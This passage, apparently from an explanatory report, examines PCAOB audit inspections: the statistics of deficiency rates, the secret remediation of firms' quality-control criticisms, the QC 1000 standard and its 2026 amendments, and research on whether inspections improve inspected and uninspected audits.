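The actual difference was 11.8 points, almost four standard errors. Under a normal approximation, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about once in 19,000 tries. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements of the 70 deficient audits instead of approximating, gives about once in 13,500, close to Kramer's figure.

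EY's deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64. An exact test puts the probability of a drop at least this large by chance at about 1 in 3,600. The normal curve gives about 1 in 5,800, but it is less accurate with so few deficient audits. Even the exact figure slightly overstates the evidence for a real change, because Kramer singled out EY for having the largest drop of the four firms.

These are the odds of seeing such a fall if nothing had changed, which differ slightly from the odds that nothing changed. They also assume that each audit is an independent draw. Audits at one firm share training, software and supervisors, so their faults tend to cluster. The true odds are therefore probably less extreme, but luck is still a poor explanation for the fall.

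But ruling out luck doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. Suppose inspectors had again proposed findings in 50 audits in 2025, and the board had then removed the findings for 30 of them. The published count would be 20 of 256. It would also be 20 of 256 if auditors had fixed the faults in those 30 audits before signing, if inspectors had picked 30 easier audits instead, or if inspectors had decided not to cite 30 borderline cases. The test uses only the four published numbers, which are the same in every case, so it gives the same odds.

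The PCAOB's comment forms and draft reports could distinguish between these explanations. If audits improved, inspectors should have written fewer comment forms. If inspectors raised the threshold for including a finding in a draft report, they should have written about as many forms but included fewer of them in the drafts. If the board removed findings, the drafts should contain more findings than the final reports. Kramer notes that the PCAOB lets firms show this material to their clients' audit committees, and urges the committees to ask for it. Kramer also thinks Congress could obtain it.

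### Do findings track other signs of a bad audit?

A falling deficiency rate would be more convincing evidence of better audits if other measures of audit quality also improved. In 2019, Aobdia examined whether such measures are related to inspection results. He compared 15 measures that academics use as proxies for audit quality with confidential results for individual audits, from both PCAOB inspections and the firms' own internal inspections. Three were significantly associated with both sets of results: whether the company later restated its accounts, the size of the audit fee, and whether the company avoided reporting a loss.

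The link with restatements suggests that inspectors find problems that matter to investors, not just poor documentation. But the three measures do not include abnormal accruals or going-concern opinions, which many studies of inspection rely on. A study that measures quality by accruals may therefore disagree with one that uses inspection findings, even if neither is wrong. Aobdia's data come from earlier inspections, so they cannot show how strict inspectors were in 2025. If the 2025 improvement is real, fewer of these clients should restate their accounts over the next few years.

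### A proposed severity scale

A single deficiency rate counts an audit in which the auditor failed to test a control the same as one in which the company had to restate its accounts. In discussion slides from 2026, which the board has not endorsed, PCAOB staff suggest replacing Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a single scale for grading each finding.

| Proposed grade | When it would apply |
|---|---|
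| Audit Failure / Not Independent | The firm lacked sufficient evidence for an opinion and should do more work to support it, or the firm may not be independent of its client. |
| Improvement Required | The firm made a significant error or broke a rule in a significant way, but its other evidence was enough to support the opinion without more work. |
| No / Limited Improvement Required | Inspectors found nothing wrong, or nothing significant. |

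Some findings that now appear in Part I.A would become audit failures, and others would move down to "Improvement Required". The PCAOB would also start publishing the significant findings about audit evidence that it now omits, and stop publishing minor breaches of other rules. Readers would learn more about how serious each fault was, and the PCAOB could explicitly call the worst cases audit failures.

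To choose a grade, inspectors would consider how large an error the fault could have allowed, how it might affect people who use the accounts, and what other evidence the auditor had. They would also consider the results of any extra work the firm did after the inspection, which would bring some hindsight into the grade. If two auditors skipped the same test, the one whose client's figures later turned out to be right might get the milder grade, although neither knew the answer when signing. Firms would also have more grounds to dispute grades, and would routinely argue that the rest of their evidence was good enough to avoid the most severe one.

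The change would also make new deficiency rates hard to compare with old ones. If inspectors had graded only half of the Big Four's 20 deficient audits in 2025 as failures, the headline rate would have been 4 percent instead of 8, with no difference in the quality of the audits. To allow comparison, the PCAOB would need to regrade several years of past findings or report both measures for a while.

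## Quality-control criticisms and the twelve months to fix them

Part II of the inspection report is the PCAOB's main way of improving the audits that its inspectors don't review. There the PCAOB criticises the firm's quality control, meaning the training, staffing, supervision, audit methods and internal checks that shape all the firm's audits.

### Inferring a fault in the system

Inspectors review some of a firm's policies directly, but they also infer faults in its system from patterns in the audits they read. Aobdia (2016) quotes an example from the 2007 inspection of Deloitte in slides on how the internal workings of the biggest audit firms affect their audits. Seven audits had Part I.A deficiencies involving managers' estimates, such as the bank's 2 percent for bad loans. Inspectors found less serious weaknesses in the testing of estimates in eight audits, including two of those seven.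 Because 13 audits showed much the same fault, the PCAOB doubted that Deloitte's system did enough to make its auditors test estimates properly.

That inference depends on how many faults a sound quality-control system would let through. Suppose individual lapses leave estimates poorly tested in 10 percent of audits even at a well-run firm. If inspectors read 60 of its audits, they would find the fault in about six on average, and in 13 or more less than 1 percent of the time. If they read three audits at a small firm with the same fault rate, they would find it in two or more about 3 percent of the time. Inspectors look for many kinds of fault at well over a hundred small firms a year, so they will sometimes mistake a coincidence for a pattern. Risk-based selection makes the inference harder, because hard audits probably contain more faults even at good firms.

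Other criticisms need less inference. In 2012, PCAOB inspectors examined three BDO audits that the firm's internal inspectors had already reviewed. They found six Part I.A deficiencies that the internal inspectors had missed, all in areas those inspectors had covered.

### Secrecy in exchange for repair

Section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids the PCAOB to publish a quality-control criticism if the firm addresses it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the date of the report. If the firm fails to do so, the PCAOB publishes the criticism. The threat of publication motivates firms only if they expect clients or investors to react.

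The threat of publication works because the PCAOB initially withholds its criticism. If it published the criticism immediately, the firm would have less to gain from a quick repair. But withholding it means that investors and audit committees may rely for years on a firm whose quality-control system the PCAOB considers defective, and they never learn what was wrong if the repair succeeds.

The law does not define satisfaction. The board decided in 2006 that a firm must show "substantial, good faith progress" towards the relevant quality-control objectives, and the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process* (2013) repeats this test. A firm can therefore keep a criticism secret without fully fixing the fault. The board also lets each firm choose its remedy, because it believes the firm knows best how to run its own operations.

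If a firm submits nothing by the deadline, the PCAOB automatically publishes the criticisms. If the firm submits evidence and the PCAOB rejects it, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, according to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023). The PCAOB then publishes the criticisms unless the SEC overturns its decision.

### From the audit year to the decision

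PCAOB staff illustrated the timetable in 2026 with an annual firm and its audits of 2024 accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2024 | The clients' financial year ends |
| April to August 2025 | Inspectors examine the audits |
| March 31, 2026 | Date of the inspection report, which starts the 12 months |
| March 31, 2027 | Deadline for the repair and for the firm's evidence of it |
| July to December 2027 | Staff's proposed target for the board's decision |

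The board aims to decide within four to nine months after the deadline. In the past, decisions have taken from four months to three years. If this one took three years, the board would rule on the firm in March 2030, more than five years after the clients' year-end. By then, the firm could have audited five more years of accounts without investors knowing about the criticism.

The firm has more than 12 months to fix the criticisms, because it sees a draft report some weeks before the final one and often receives written comments during the inspection. If it started in August 2025, it would have about 19 months. PCAOB staff expect firms inspected annually to send a preliminary plan within 60 days of the report and encourage other firms to do so within six months.

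Staff comment on these plans, but in a 2024 supplement to their guidance they insist that they are not the firm's collaborators or coaches. They have since suggested a call within a month of the report, followed by staff feedback on the causes of the fault and the planned remedies. Earlier feedback should keep firms from spending the year on a remedy that doesn't address the fault. Staff would also find it harder to reject a plan they had helped to shape.

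### What counts as a repair

Staff judge each remedy on five criteria, then recommend a decision to the board. The table also lists some warning signs from the PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*, which staff prepared in 2026 and the board has not approved.

| Criterion | What staff ask | What counts against the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Does the remedy differ from what the firm was doing when the fault arose? | Cosmetic updates, or a repeat of earlier efforts |
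| Relevance | Does it address this criticism and its cause? | A partial response, or no link to the cause |
| Design | Could it work, given its scope? | Tools that auditors may choose not to use |
| Implementation | Was it running within the 12 months? | Unexplained delay, or a limited rollout |
| Execution and effectiveness | Is it working, or likely to work? | No monitoring, or no evidence that auditors follow it |

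Staff ignore remedies that begin after the deadline. If a remedy, such as a large software project, could not have been finished in a year, they may give the firm credit for progress against a realistic plan.

The effectiveness criterion relies partly on the firm's own monitoring, which may make the firm look better than it is. Aobdia's *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality* uses confidential PCAOB data and finds that partners can often predict which of their audits the firm's internal inspectors will choose, and that teams concentrate their effort on those audits. PCAOB staff tell firms to submit all relevant monitoring results and warn that a selective submission could lead to an enforcement case. In 2009 the PCAOB revoked the registration of Drakeford & Drakeford, partly because the firm had misled it about documents offered as proof of improvement.

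Staff ask more of a firm when a criticism recurs. They generally treat it as a repeat if it appears in two consecutive reports, even under a different label. If a firm is criticised one year for how it tests the assumptions behind business acquisitions, and the next for how it tests those behind other estimates, the second criticism would probably count as a repeat. A remedy that satisfied the board the first time may not do so again, which implies that some faults persist after a favourable decision. Staff also urge firms with persistent faults to consider causes other than technical skill, such as the firm's culture.

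### What passed and failed at 34 firms

The PCAOB staff's 2026 *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* compares remedies that passed with remedies that failed. It covers 19 annually inspected firms, with inspections from 2016 to 2023, and 15 triennially inspected firms, with inspections from 2021 to 2025. Large and small firms alike tended to pass when they combined several measures aimed at a specific cause, and to fail when their measures were narrow or repetitive, or when they offered assurances without evidence.

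The PCAOB was far more likely to accept a firm's fixes for first-time criticisms than for repeated ones. Some faults are easy to fix. For example, a firm that omits required messages to audit committees can give its auditors a mandatory template that lists them all. Problems with engagement quality review, in which an experienced auditor from outside the team checks its main judgments before the firm signs the audit report, were much harder to fix. Criticisms of these reviews often recurred, and when they did, PCAOB staff considered changes in personnel critical. Successful remedies included hiring a dedicated reviewer, paying an experienced outsider to do the reviews, and moving work away from overloaded partners.

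Training alone seldom fixed a repeat criticism. It helps auditors who do not know what to do, but it does not give more time to a reviewing partner who knows the rules and has only two evenings to check an audit. Firms that gave "lack of knowledge" as the cause tended to prescribe generic courses, which staff found did not work. Some firms also failed to deliver the courses properly. In one case, only two of the seven partners who reviewed other teams' audits attended.

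Staff do not let good results in later inspections make up for a poorly designed plan. They give no reason, but the policy is sensible because later inspections cover few audits, and a small sample can produce good results by chance. The improvement may also have come from something temporary, such as a quiet year or an unusually capable team.

A firm with a strong plan and evidence for it can pass even when later inspections find the same fault again. A favourable decision is therefore stronger evidence that the firm made a serious effort than that its audits improved. The staff analysis describes what the PCAOB accepted, but it does not count the passes and failures or test whether firms with accepted plans later did better audits.

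### One criticism, two responses

Suppose the bank's audit firm receives a second criticism about estimates because inspectors found that its auditors had accepted managers' figures for bad loans, unsold stock and warranty claims without testing the assumptions. The two responses below are hypothetical but draw on examples in the staff's analysis.

In the failing response, the firm writes that its auditors always exercise due care. It repeats last year's online course on estimates, without a test at the end, and offers its bank auditors an optional worksheet for loan losses. Repeating the course does not count as a change, and the worksheet covers only one of the three kinds of estimate. The firm has no record of who took the course or used the worksheet, so PCAOB staff cannot tell whether either had any effect.

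In the passing response, the firm interviews the teams, reads their files, and finds that they left estimates until the last fortnight of the audit and gave them to junior staff. It moves the work earlier and assigns more experienced people. It also introduces a mandatory work paper, based on the PCAOB's standard for estimates, that covers every type of estimate and requires a comparison with past results. All the relevant staff take a course based on the firm's own failed audits and must pass a test. Before the deadline, reviewers check a selection of audits that have not yet been signed, find two teams filling in the new paper carelessly, and have them redo the work. The firm sends the PCAOB all these results, including those for the two careless teams.

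The first plan would let the auditor who wrote that 2 percent "seemed reasonable" write the same note again, while the second would require that auditor to look up how many loans the bank had actually lost.

### Firms that lost the protection

The PCAOB first published criticisms of a Big Four firm's quality control in 2011, when it released Part II of Deloitte's 2007 inspection report, including the criticism about estimates. It later did the same with PwC. In March 2013, Going Concern relayed a Reuters report that, according to an internal PwC memo, the PCAOB was about to fault the firm for failing to promptly fix problems inspectors had found in audits from 2007 and 2008.

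By October 2016 the PCAOB had also published criticisms from BDO's 2012 inspection, including the one about internal inspectors. On January 25, 2019, it released Part II of KPMG's reports for 2014 and 2015. In two successive rounds, the threat of publication had not been enough to make KPMG fix firm-wide faults.

These cases show that the PCAOB will carry out its threat to publish criticisms, even against the largest firms. Outsiders can't tell from them how often the threat works, because criticisms that firms address in time stay secret. Publication can also take years. Deloitte's criticisms came out about four years after the inspection.

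### Do these criticisms predict bad audits?

If Part II identifies real faults in a firm's system, the firm's other audits should be worse too. Aobdia (2020), in *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies*, tested this with confidential Part II findings and found that firms with more quality-control deficiencies did lower-quality audits. Failing to fix the deficiencies also appeared to harm audit quality.

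Aobdia, who did the work as a research fellow at the PCAOB, described an early version of the study in slides from 2016. He measured deficiencies at the eight largest US firms partly by counting the words in Part II, and compared the counts with the outcomes of 27,837 audits from 2004 to 2013. Clients of firms with longer criticisms were more likely to restate their accounts and to narrowly avoid reporting a loss. Inspectors were also more likely to find Part I.A deficiencies at those firms the following year. Abnormal accruals showed no such pattern.

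The restatement result matters most because inspectors never read the great majority of those audits. It suggests that patterns in the inspected files are informative about the rest of the firm.

Aobdia also looked at the share of criticisms that each firm had remediated. In the early version, the odds of a restatement were about a third lower at a firm that had remediated every criticism than at one that had remediated none (e^−0.401 ≈ 0.67). Part I.A deficiencies fell even more steeply with remediation, but that result is partly circular because PCAOB staff consider later inspections when they judge whether a firm has remediated a criticism. The restatement result mostly avoids this problem. But well-managed firms may both satisfy the PCAOB and do good audits, so remediation may not have caused the difference.

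The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of audits suggests, because all of a firm's clients share its quality-control score for the year. Eight firms over ten years supply at most 80 different scores. The early version's significance tests allowed for similarities between audits of the same client but not between clients of the same firm, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

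Where the PCAOB had criticised the tone set by a firm's leaders, audits took about 13 percent more hours and earned about $33 less per hour, so those firms seem to have worked inefficiently. Firms with more faults in how they performed individual audits spent fewer hours per audit, which Aobdia reads as a sign of shirking. Requiring auditors to work longer might therefore help the second group of firms but do little for the first.

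### The new standard, QC 1000

The quality-control standards the PCAOB enforces are older than the PCAOB. They include rules the AICPA wrote for its section whose members reviewed one another. According to PCAOB (2025), these interim standards remain in force until December 15, 2026, when QC 1000 replaces them.

QC 1000 requires a firm to identify what could undermine the quality of its audits, design responses, monitor them and fix the ones that fail. The interim standards already require firms to monitor their own audit work. QC 1000 adds a requirement to evaluate the whole quality-control system every year, reach a formal conclusion and report it to the PCAOB on a new form, which key staff certify.

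The PCAOB adopted the standard, QC 1000, in May 2024 and the SEC approved it that September. Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner, voted against it. She agreed that the old standards needed an overhaul but thought the PCAOB had cut the process short. QC 1000 was due to take effect in December 2025, but in August 2025 the PCAOB postponed it for a year because some firms faced problems they might not be able to solve in time.

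The board then amended the standard, QC 1000, in September 2026. The most disputed change removed the requirement that every firm with more than 100 issuer clients appoint at least one independent external reviewer to assess its judgments about its own quality control. Only 14 firms had that many clients in 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*.

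According to Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, the PCAOB's chair, Logothetis, argued that a reviewer whom the firm chooses, pays and can dismiss would have reasons to please the firm. Members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group had asked the board to keep the reviewer, saying that a firm's system needs some independent challenge. George Botic, a board member, voted for the amendments but would have considered keeping the requirement for the five firms with more than 500 issuer clients. He doubted that cost was a serious obstacle for them.

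Logothetis's objection is valid but limited. Companies also pay their own auditors, and Congress addressed that by having the audit committee choose the auditor. Under a similar safeguard, someone outside the firm would have appointed and paid the external reviewer. Logothetis acknowledged that this would make the role more effective, but thought it would be hard to arrange at private firms.

Another amendment received less attention but more directly affects whether firms correct a fault in their other audits. When a firm finds a fault in one audit, PCAOB (2026) now requires it to check for similar faults elsewhere only if the fault left, or could leave, a conclusion wrong or without enough evidence. This will save firms time on trivial matters. But the PCAOB based its criticism of Deloitte partly on eight audits with lesser faults, and a firm that does not follow up such faults may miss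 the pattern.

Other amendments exempt firms that do no audits under PCAOB standards and cut how long firms must keep quality-control records from seven years to five. Firms may also choose the date of their annual evaluation, which had been September 30. The SEC approved the package on November 2, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

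QC 1000 will therefore take effect on December 15 with its annual evaluation unchanged but without the outside check on it. Nobody can yet know whether the standard will improve audits. Before the amendments, firms were to make their first evaluations as of September 30, 2027, and report them by November 30, according to PolicyRisk's *Auditors Gain Year-Long Breather on New Rules*.

Logothetis thinks many faults in individual audits result from faults in the firm's quality-control system. In remarks on the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* in June 2026, he said he hoped to pilot inspections centred on QC 1000 in 2027 and introduce them fully in 2028. If he is right about the causes, such inspections could protect far more investors than a review of 64 files. They would also move more of the PCAOB's work into Part II, where section 104(g)(2) keeps criticisms secret. PCAOB staff have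 proposed that inspection reports include any conclusion a firm has published about its own quality control, so for a year or more investors might see the firm's conclusion but not the inspectors' criticisms.

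## Effects on inspected audits and on audits that were not inspected

PCAOB inspectors review about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits that each of the largest firms performs a year, so researchers have also looked for effects on the rest of a firm's work.

### Correction, deterrence and learning

Inspection could improve audits in three ways. One is by correcting the audit that was inspected. If inspectors find that a bank's auditor never tested the bank's 2 percent figure for bad loans, the auditor tests it, either at once or in the next year's audit. This benefits only that bank and its shareholders.

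Another mechanism is deterrence, in which auditors take more care with every client because inspectors might pick any of them. Partners also have personal reasons to worry. Interview research cited in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that critical inspection reports harm auditors' careers. In serious cases, fines and bans add to the pressure.

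Inspection could also work through learning. The partner who failed to test the bank's figure might start testing such figures at other banks, or the firm might require all its auditors to compare them with past losses.

The three mechanisms predict different patterns:

| | Audit with a finding | Inspected audit without a finding | Audits that inspectors did not read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Improves after the inspection | No change | No change |
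| Deterrence | Improves before any inspection | Improves before any inspection | Improve too, most of all where selection is likeliest |
| Learning | Improves after the inspection | Little change | Improve after a finding elsewhere in the firm, mainly in the area criticised |

Deterrence is the hardest effect to detect. Suppose auditors' fear of being selected for inspection cuts the share of faulty audits at a firm from 20 percent to 10 percent. A researcher who compares inspected and uninspected audits will find that 10 percent are faulty in both groups and may conclude that inspection has no effect.

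### More hours after a finding

*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on individual audits. Published inspection reports do not name the clients, so outsiders cannot follow an audit after inspectors criticise it. Aobdia could because he was working at the PCAOB, which gave him its inspection data for 2003 to 2013 with the clients' names. For the eight largest firms, he also had each audit team's hours from 2008 to 2013, broken down by seniority. The PCAOB checked his work for confidential details but could not stop him from publishing unwelcome results, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018).

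In the year after a Part I finding, total audit hours on the same client rose 9 percent and partner hours rose 20 percent, compared with audits that were not inspected. Two years after the finding, the client was also less likely to restate its accounts.

Audit firms had argued that many inspection findings concerned minor documentation or differences of judgment. A firm that only needed tidier files would probably give the work to junior staff, so the partners' extra hours suggest that firms did more than tidy their files. But extra hours can also go into paperwork, so the fall in restatements is the more important result for investors.

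Auditors also put more hours into audits that inspectors had not reviewed if the same partner or office had received a finding on another client. Correction alone cannot explain the extra hours. They could result from learning or from stronger deterrence, because a partner who has just received a finding may expect inspectors to look at other clients. Distinguishing learning from deterrence would require knowing where the extra hours went. A partner who had learned to test loan losses would spend them on loan losses, while a partner worried about another inspection would probably spend them on the areas inspectors usually review.

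The gains in quality were largest when the firm also received a Part II finding, which identifies a firm-wide fault. This fits the learning mechanism and supports the PCAOB's plan to centre inspections on firms' quality-control systems. But if deterrence also matters, the plan has a drawback, because inspectors would open fewer audit files and partners would have less reason to fear inspection of their own.

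Part of the apparent improvement may reflect changes in who audited whom. After an inspection finding at one of the larger firms, the client was more likely to leave, and the firm was more likely to drop a difficult client. A firm that drops clients who withhold information will have better audits on average even if its methods stay the same.

### Less work after a clean inspection

About 72 percent of the inspected audits in Aobdia's data had no Part I finding. Audit quality on these engagements fell the next year, and audit hours fell two years later.

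Aobdia suggests two reasons why auditors may do less work for a client after a clean inspection. Inspectors are less likely to choose the same client the following year, so deterrence weakens. The auditor also learns that the work met or exceeded the standard, and a firm on a fixed fee earns more by doing no more than the standard requires. On this account, auditors move towards the least work that would avoid a finding, whether that means doing more or less than before.

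Quality fell along with hours, which suggests the extra work had not been wasted. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry reduced neither hours nor quality. Aobdia thinks their clients hire them for better work and would notice if it slipped. Most clients distinguish only between the Big Four and everyone else, so auditors who don't specialise gain little from exceeding the standard.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much relaxation matters. If inspectors read 50 audits at a large firm and 72 percent are clean, 14 audits have findings and 36 do not. Treat all the audits as equally large. Nine percent more work on 14 audits equals 1.26 audits' worth of extra hours, and a cut of 3.5 percent on the other 36 would cancel it:

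14 × 9% = 36 × 3.5%.

Spillovers could easily outweigh both of these effects. If each of the 14 findings led to 1 percent more work on 20 other audits in the same office, the firm would add 14 × 20 × 1% = 2.8 audits' worth of hours, more than twice the direct gain. The case for inspection therefore depends less on a finding's effect on the inspected audit than on how widely it affects the firm's other audits. Aobdia judges the net effect positive, partly because clean inspections involve so few of a firm's audits.

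He proposes making selection less predictable, for instance by choosing some audits at random. Teams already prepare for their firms' own internal inspections, which are often predictable. Aobdia and Petacchi find some evidence in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that clients' accounts improve in the year of such an inspection. After a good rating, the team's effort returns to its earlier level.

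Auditors' preparation for an expected inspection is about as clear a sign of deterrence as researchers have, because it happens before anyone has pointed out a fault. But auditors take this extra care only on the audits they expect inspectors to read, and only for about as long as they expect it.

### Regression to the mean

Aobdia's pattern, in which audits improve after a finding and get worse after a clean result, could also arise from regression to the mean, even if inspection had no effect. An audit can go badly because the partner is careless, but also because of bad luck, such as a manager falling ill or the client changing its software. Such bad luck seldom affects the same audit two years in a row, so audits chosen because they went badly will do better the next year on average, and audits chosen because they went well will do worse.

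Suppose inspectors read 100 audits. Careful partners run 50 of them, and each of those audits has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault each year. Careless partners run the other 50, where the chance is 30 percent. Inspectors spot every fault, and nobody changes anything in response.

In the first year, inspectors find 5 faulty audits among the careful partners' 50 and 15 among the careless partners' 50. In the second year, the expected number of faulty audits is (5 × 0.1) + (15 × 0.3) = 5 among the 20 that had findings in the first year. It is (45 × 0.1) + (35 × 0.3) = 15 among the 80 that were clean.

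| Result in year 1 | Audits | Faulty in year 1 | Faulty in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 20 | 20 (100%) | 5 (25%) |
| No finding | 80 | 0 (0%) | 15 (19%) |
| All inspected audits | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |

The partners behaved exactly as before, and the total number of faults is unchanged. A naive reader of this table would still conclude that findings fix three-quarters of bad audits and that clean inspections make a fifth of good ones bad.

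Now suppose that a finding halves a partner's chance of another fault, so the rate in the first group falls to 12.5 percent in the second year. The benefit of inspection is the difference between 12.5 and 25 percent, not between 12.5 and 100. But nobody observes the 25 percent, because it is the rate that would have occurred without a finding.

Comparing inspected audits with uninspected ones, as Aobdia did, does not fully solve this problem, because audits with findings come mostly from bad years, while uninspected audits come from the usual mix of good and bad years. If a team gets a finding because it was short of staff, its hours will probably rise the next year, when it is back to full strength, regardless of what inspectors do. If the whole team was overstretched, hours on the partner's other clients will probably rise too.

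Some of his results are hard to explain by luck, though. Regression to the mean should be weakest for faults that persist from year to year, as faults in a firm's system tend to do, yet quality improved most where the fault was firm-wide. Regression should also be strongest in the first year, but the hours spent on clean audits fell only in the second, which looks more like a decision by the firm. The immediate fall in quality after a clean result is the finding most easily explained by luck.

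Risk-based selection also makes the effect of inspections harder to measure, because inspected clients differ from the rest before the inspection. A company in the middle of a complicated merger will need more audit hours for a year or two, and inspectors are also more likely to pick its audit. If its auditor's hours rise after the inspection, the merger may be the reason.

Random selection would solve both problems. The PCAOB has chosen some audits at random since 2016, but Aobdia's data end before then. A researcher with the clients' names could compare all the randomly chosen audits, whether or not they had findings, with audits that were in the random draw but not chosen. The two groups would have had the same mix of good and bad years, so any later difference would be the net effect of being inspected, including any relaxation.

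The sample would be small. If each Big Four firm had 12 randomly selected audits a year, as EY recently did, there would be 480 in ten years. With a normal restatement rate of 4 percent, the standard error would be about 0.9 percentage points, just small enough to detect a fall from 4 percent to 2. The comparison still would not measure deterrence, because the audits that were not selected had the same chance of being inspected.

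### Internal-control audits after a critical report

Another approach is to compare firms that inspectors criticised heavily with firms they criticised lightly. DeFond and Lennox did this for ICFR audits.

The study covers a period when regulators were worried about audits of internal controls. The share of Big Four clients receiving adverse opinions, which warn of a material weakness in the client's controls, fell from 10.0 percent in 2005 to 1.9 percent in 2010. The SEC suspected that auditors had stopped looking hard enough, though companies might instead have repaired their controls. The PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on control audits from 2010. The share of inspected Big Four audits with deficiencies in control auditing then rose from 4 percent to 33 percent in three years.

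The working version, DeFond and Lennox (2015), covers 13,933 internal-control opinions for the financial years 2010 to 2013, of which 409 were adverse. The opinions came from 8 firms inspected annually and 94 inspected triennially. For each opinion, DeFond and Lennox calculated the share of inspected audits with internal-control deficiencies in the firm's most recent inspection report. They tested whether a higher share led to more adverse opinions until the next report came out. Their model controls for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year, so it resembles a difference-in-differences comparison in which some firms receive more criticism than others.

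A firm would give adverse opinions to about 20 of every 1,000 clients if its rate of internal-control deficiencies were low (2.7 percent, the tenth percentile), and to about 52 if the rate were high (38.5 percent, the ninetieth percentile). Inspectors never read most of these clients' audits, so the result is evidence of learning across the firm.

More adverse opinions on internal controls are an improvement only if the clients' controls are weak. DeFond and Lennox therefore looked at companies that later restated their accounts for the same year, since a material misstatement implies that the controls had failed. After critical inspection reports, auditors gave more adverse opinions to these companies too. DeFond and Lennox found no sign that the extra adverse opinions went mainly to companies whose accounts were sound.

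Other checks point the same way:

- Deficiencies that had nothing to do with internal controls did not lead to more adverse opinions. If firms had simply become nervous after any bad report, these should have had an effect as well.
- Audit fees rose after critical reports at the annual firms, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work. They did not rise significantly at the triennial firms, whose clients may be less willing to pay.
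- Firms that issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results in it, so a firm could not buy leniency with warnings.

The last check also helps address regression to the mean. A firm that had one lax year should have issued unusually few adverse opinions before the inspection and then returned to normal, while a firm whose clients' controls had been getting worse should have issued unusually many. DeFond and Lennox found no significant relationship in either direction.

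The 13,933 opinions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the Big Four issued 85 percent of them and received only 16 inspection reports in four years. The researchers say their conclusions hold when they allow for similarities among clients of the same firm, but such corrections are less reliable when a few firms account for most of the data.

The improvement was also limited. Among Big Four clients whose accounts turned out to be materially wrong, the share with an adverse control opinion rose from 3.8 percent in 2010 to 9.0 percent in 2013, but it had been 19.9 percent in 2005. Even after three years of concentrated inspection, auditors had told about nine in ten of these companies that their controls were sound.

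Firms also seem to learn mainly about what inspectors look at. Inspectors examined 2,226 audits from 2010 to 2013 and reported deficiencies in 764, but only 5 of those concerned going-concern judgments. DeFond and Lennox found no link between these criticisms and later going-concern opinions. With so little feedback on the subject, firms had little to respond to.

Because every firm that audits US public companies faces inspection, DeFond and Lennox could only compare the effects of heavy and light criticism from inspectors. If inspection had improved all firms equally, their method would not have detected the improvement. They also do not establish whether the better audits of internal controls were worth the higher fees and the cost of the inspections.

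### The Big Four and smaller firms

Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia (2011), in *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality*, followed the abnormal accruals of Big Four clients through the firms' first two inspections. Abnormal accruals fell significantly in the year after the first inspection and again after the second. The decline was generally larger among companies whose accruals had been increasing profits, the companies that most worry investors.

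Two successive declines are better evidence than one, but the PCAOB began inspecting all four firms at nearly the same time. Companies were also having their first internal-control audits in those years, which could have reduced abnormal accruals even without inspections. In addition, abnormal accruals were not among the proxies that matched inspection results in Aobdia's comparison.

Audit firms of different sizes had their first inspections at different times. Khurana, Lundstrom and Raman (2021), in *PCAOB Inspections and the Differential Audit Quality Effect*, used this timing in a difference-in-differences comparison, which suggests that the first inspection improved audit quality more at the Big Four than at smaller firms. The gap was widest between the Big Four and firms inspected triennially.

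The Big Four had more money to spend on new methods and a more valuable reputation to protect. They also received more feedback, because inspectors read far more of their files. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* adds that firms inspected every three years have fewer opportunities to learn from inspectors and less exposure to enforcement.

*Audit quality following the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's operation*, which uses the accruals of US companies from 1999 to 2012, reports no significant difference in quality between Big Four clients and others after the PCAOB began work. This differs from the result of Khurana and colleagues, possibly because they measured how much each group changed around its own first inspection, and two groups can change by different amounts and still end up with similar audit quality. The paper also finds that inspections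 had more positive effects at audit firms inspected annually, as the research above does.

Annually inspected firms are larger by definition and, because of their size, might have responded better to inspectors on any schedule. The advantage of annual inspection therefore does not prove that the PCAOB should inspect small firms more often.

Studies of first inspections may understate the effect of inspection because they compare inspected firms with firms still waiting for their first visit. A small firm still waiting in 2005 knew that inspectors were coming and had good reason to prepare, so it may already have improved its audits.

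Blann, Goldman and Kleppe (2026), in *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation on Corporate Tax Planning Effectiveness*, used the staggered start of inspections to study income tax, a subject inspectors often examine. After an auditor's first year of exposure to inspection, its clients' tax accruals became more reliable. The clients also became better at tax planning, meaning they kept more of their profits after tax for the same effort and risk. The effect was stronger among clients that bought more tax services from their auditor.

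Blann and colleagues think auditors learned more about tax to satisfy inspectors and then passed some of that knowledge on to clients. If so, learning can spread beyond the audit firm, although Congress did not intend inspections to lower companies' tax bills, and cleverer tax planning may make a company's accounts harder to audit. The researchers cannot rule out that other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act caused the change. To do so, they would need auditors who were subject to the rest of the Act but not to inspection, and only foreign firms fit that description.

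### What inspectors report

DeFond and Lennox wrote in 2017 that researchers had generally found little evidence that inspections improved US audits. In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, Hanlon and Shroff (2022) judged that most of the evidence pointed to an improvement. Nobody outside the firms had seen how auditors brought it about, so Hanlon and Shroff surveyed 170 inspectors, about a quarter of the inspection staff at audit regulators in 20 countries.

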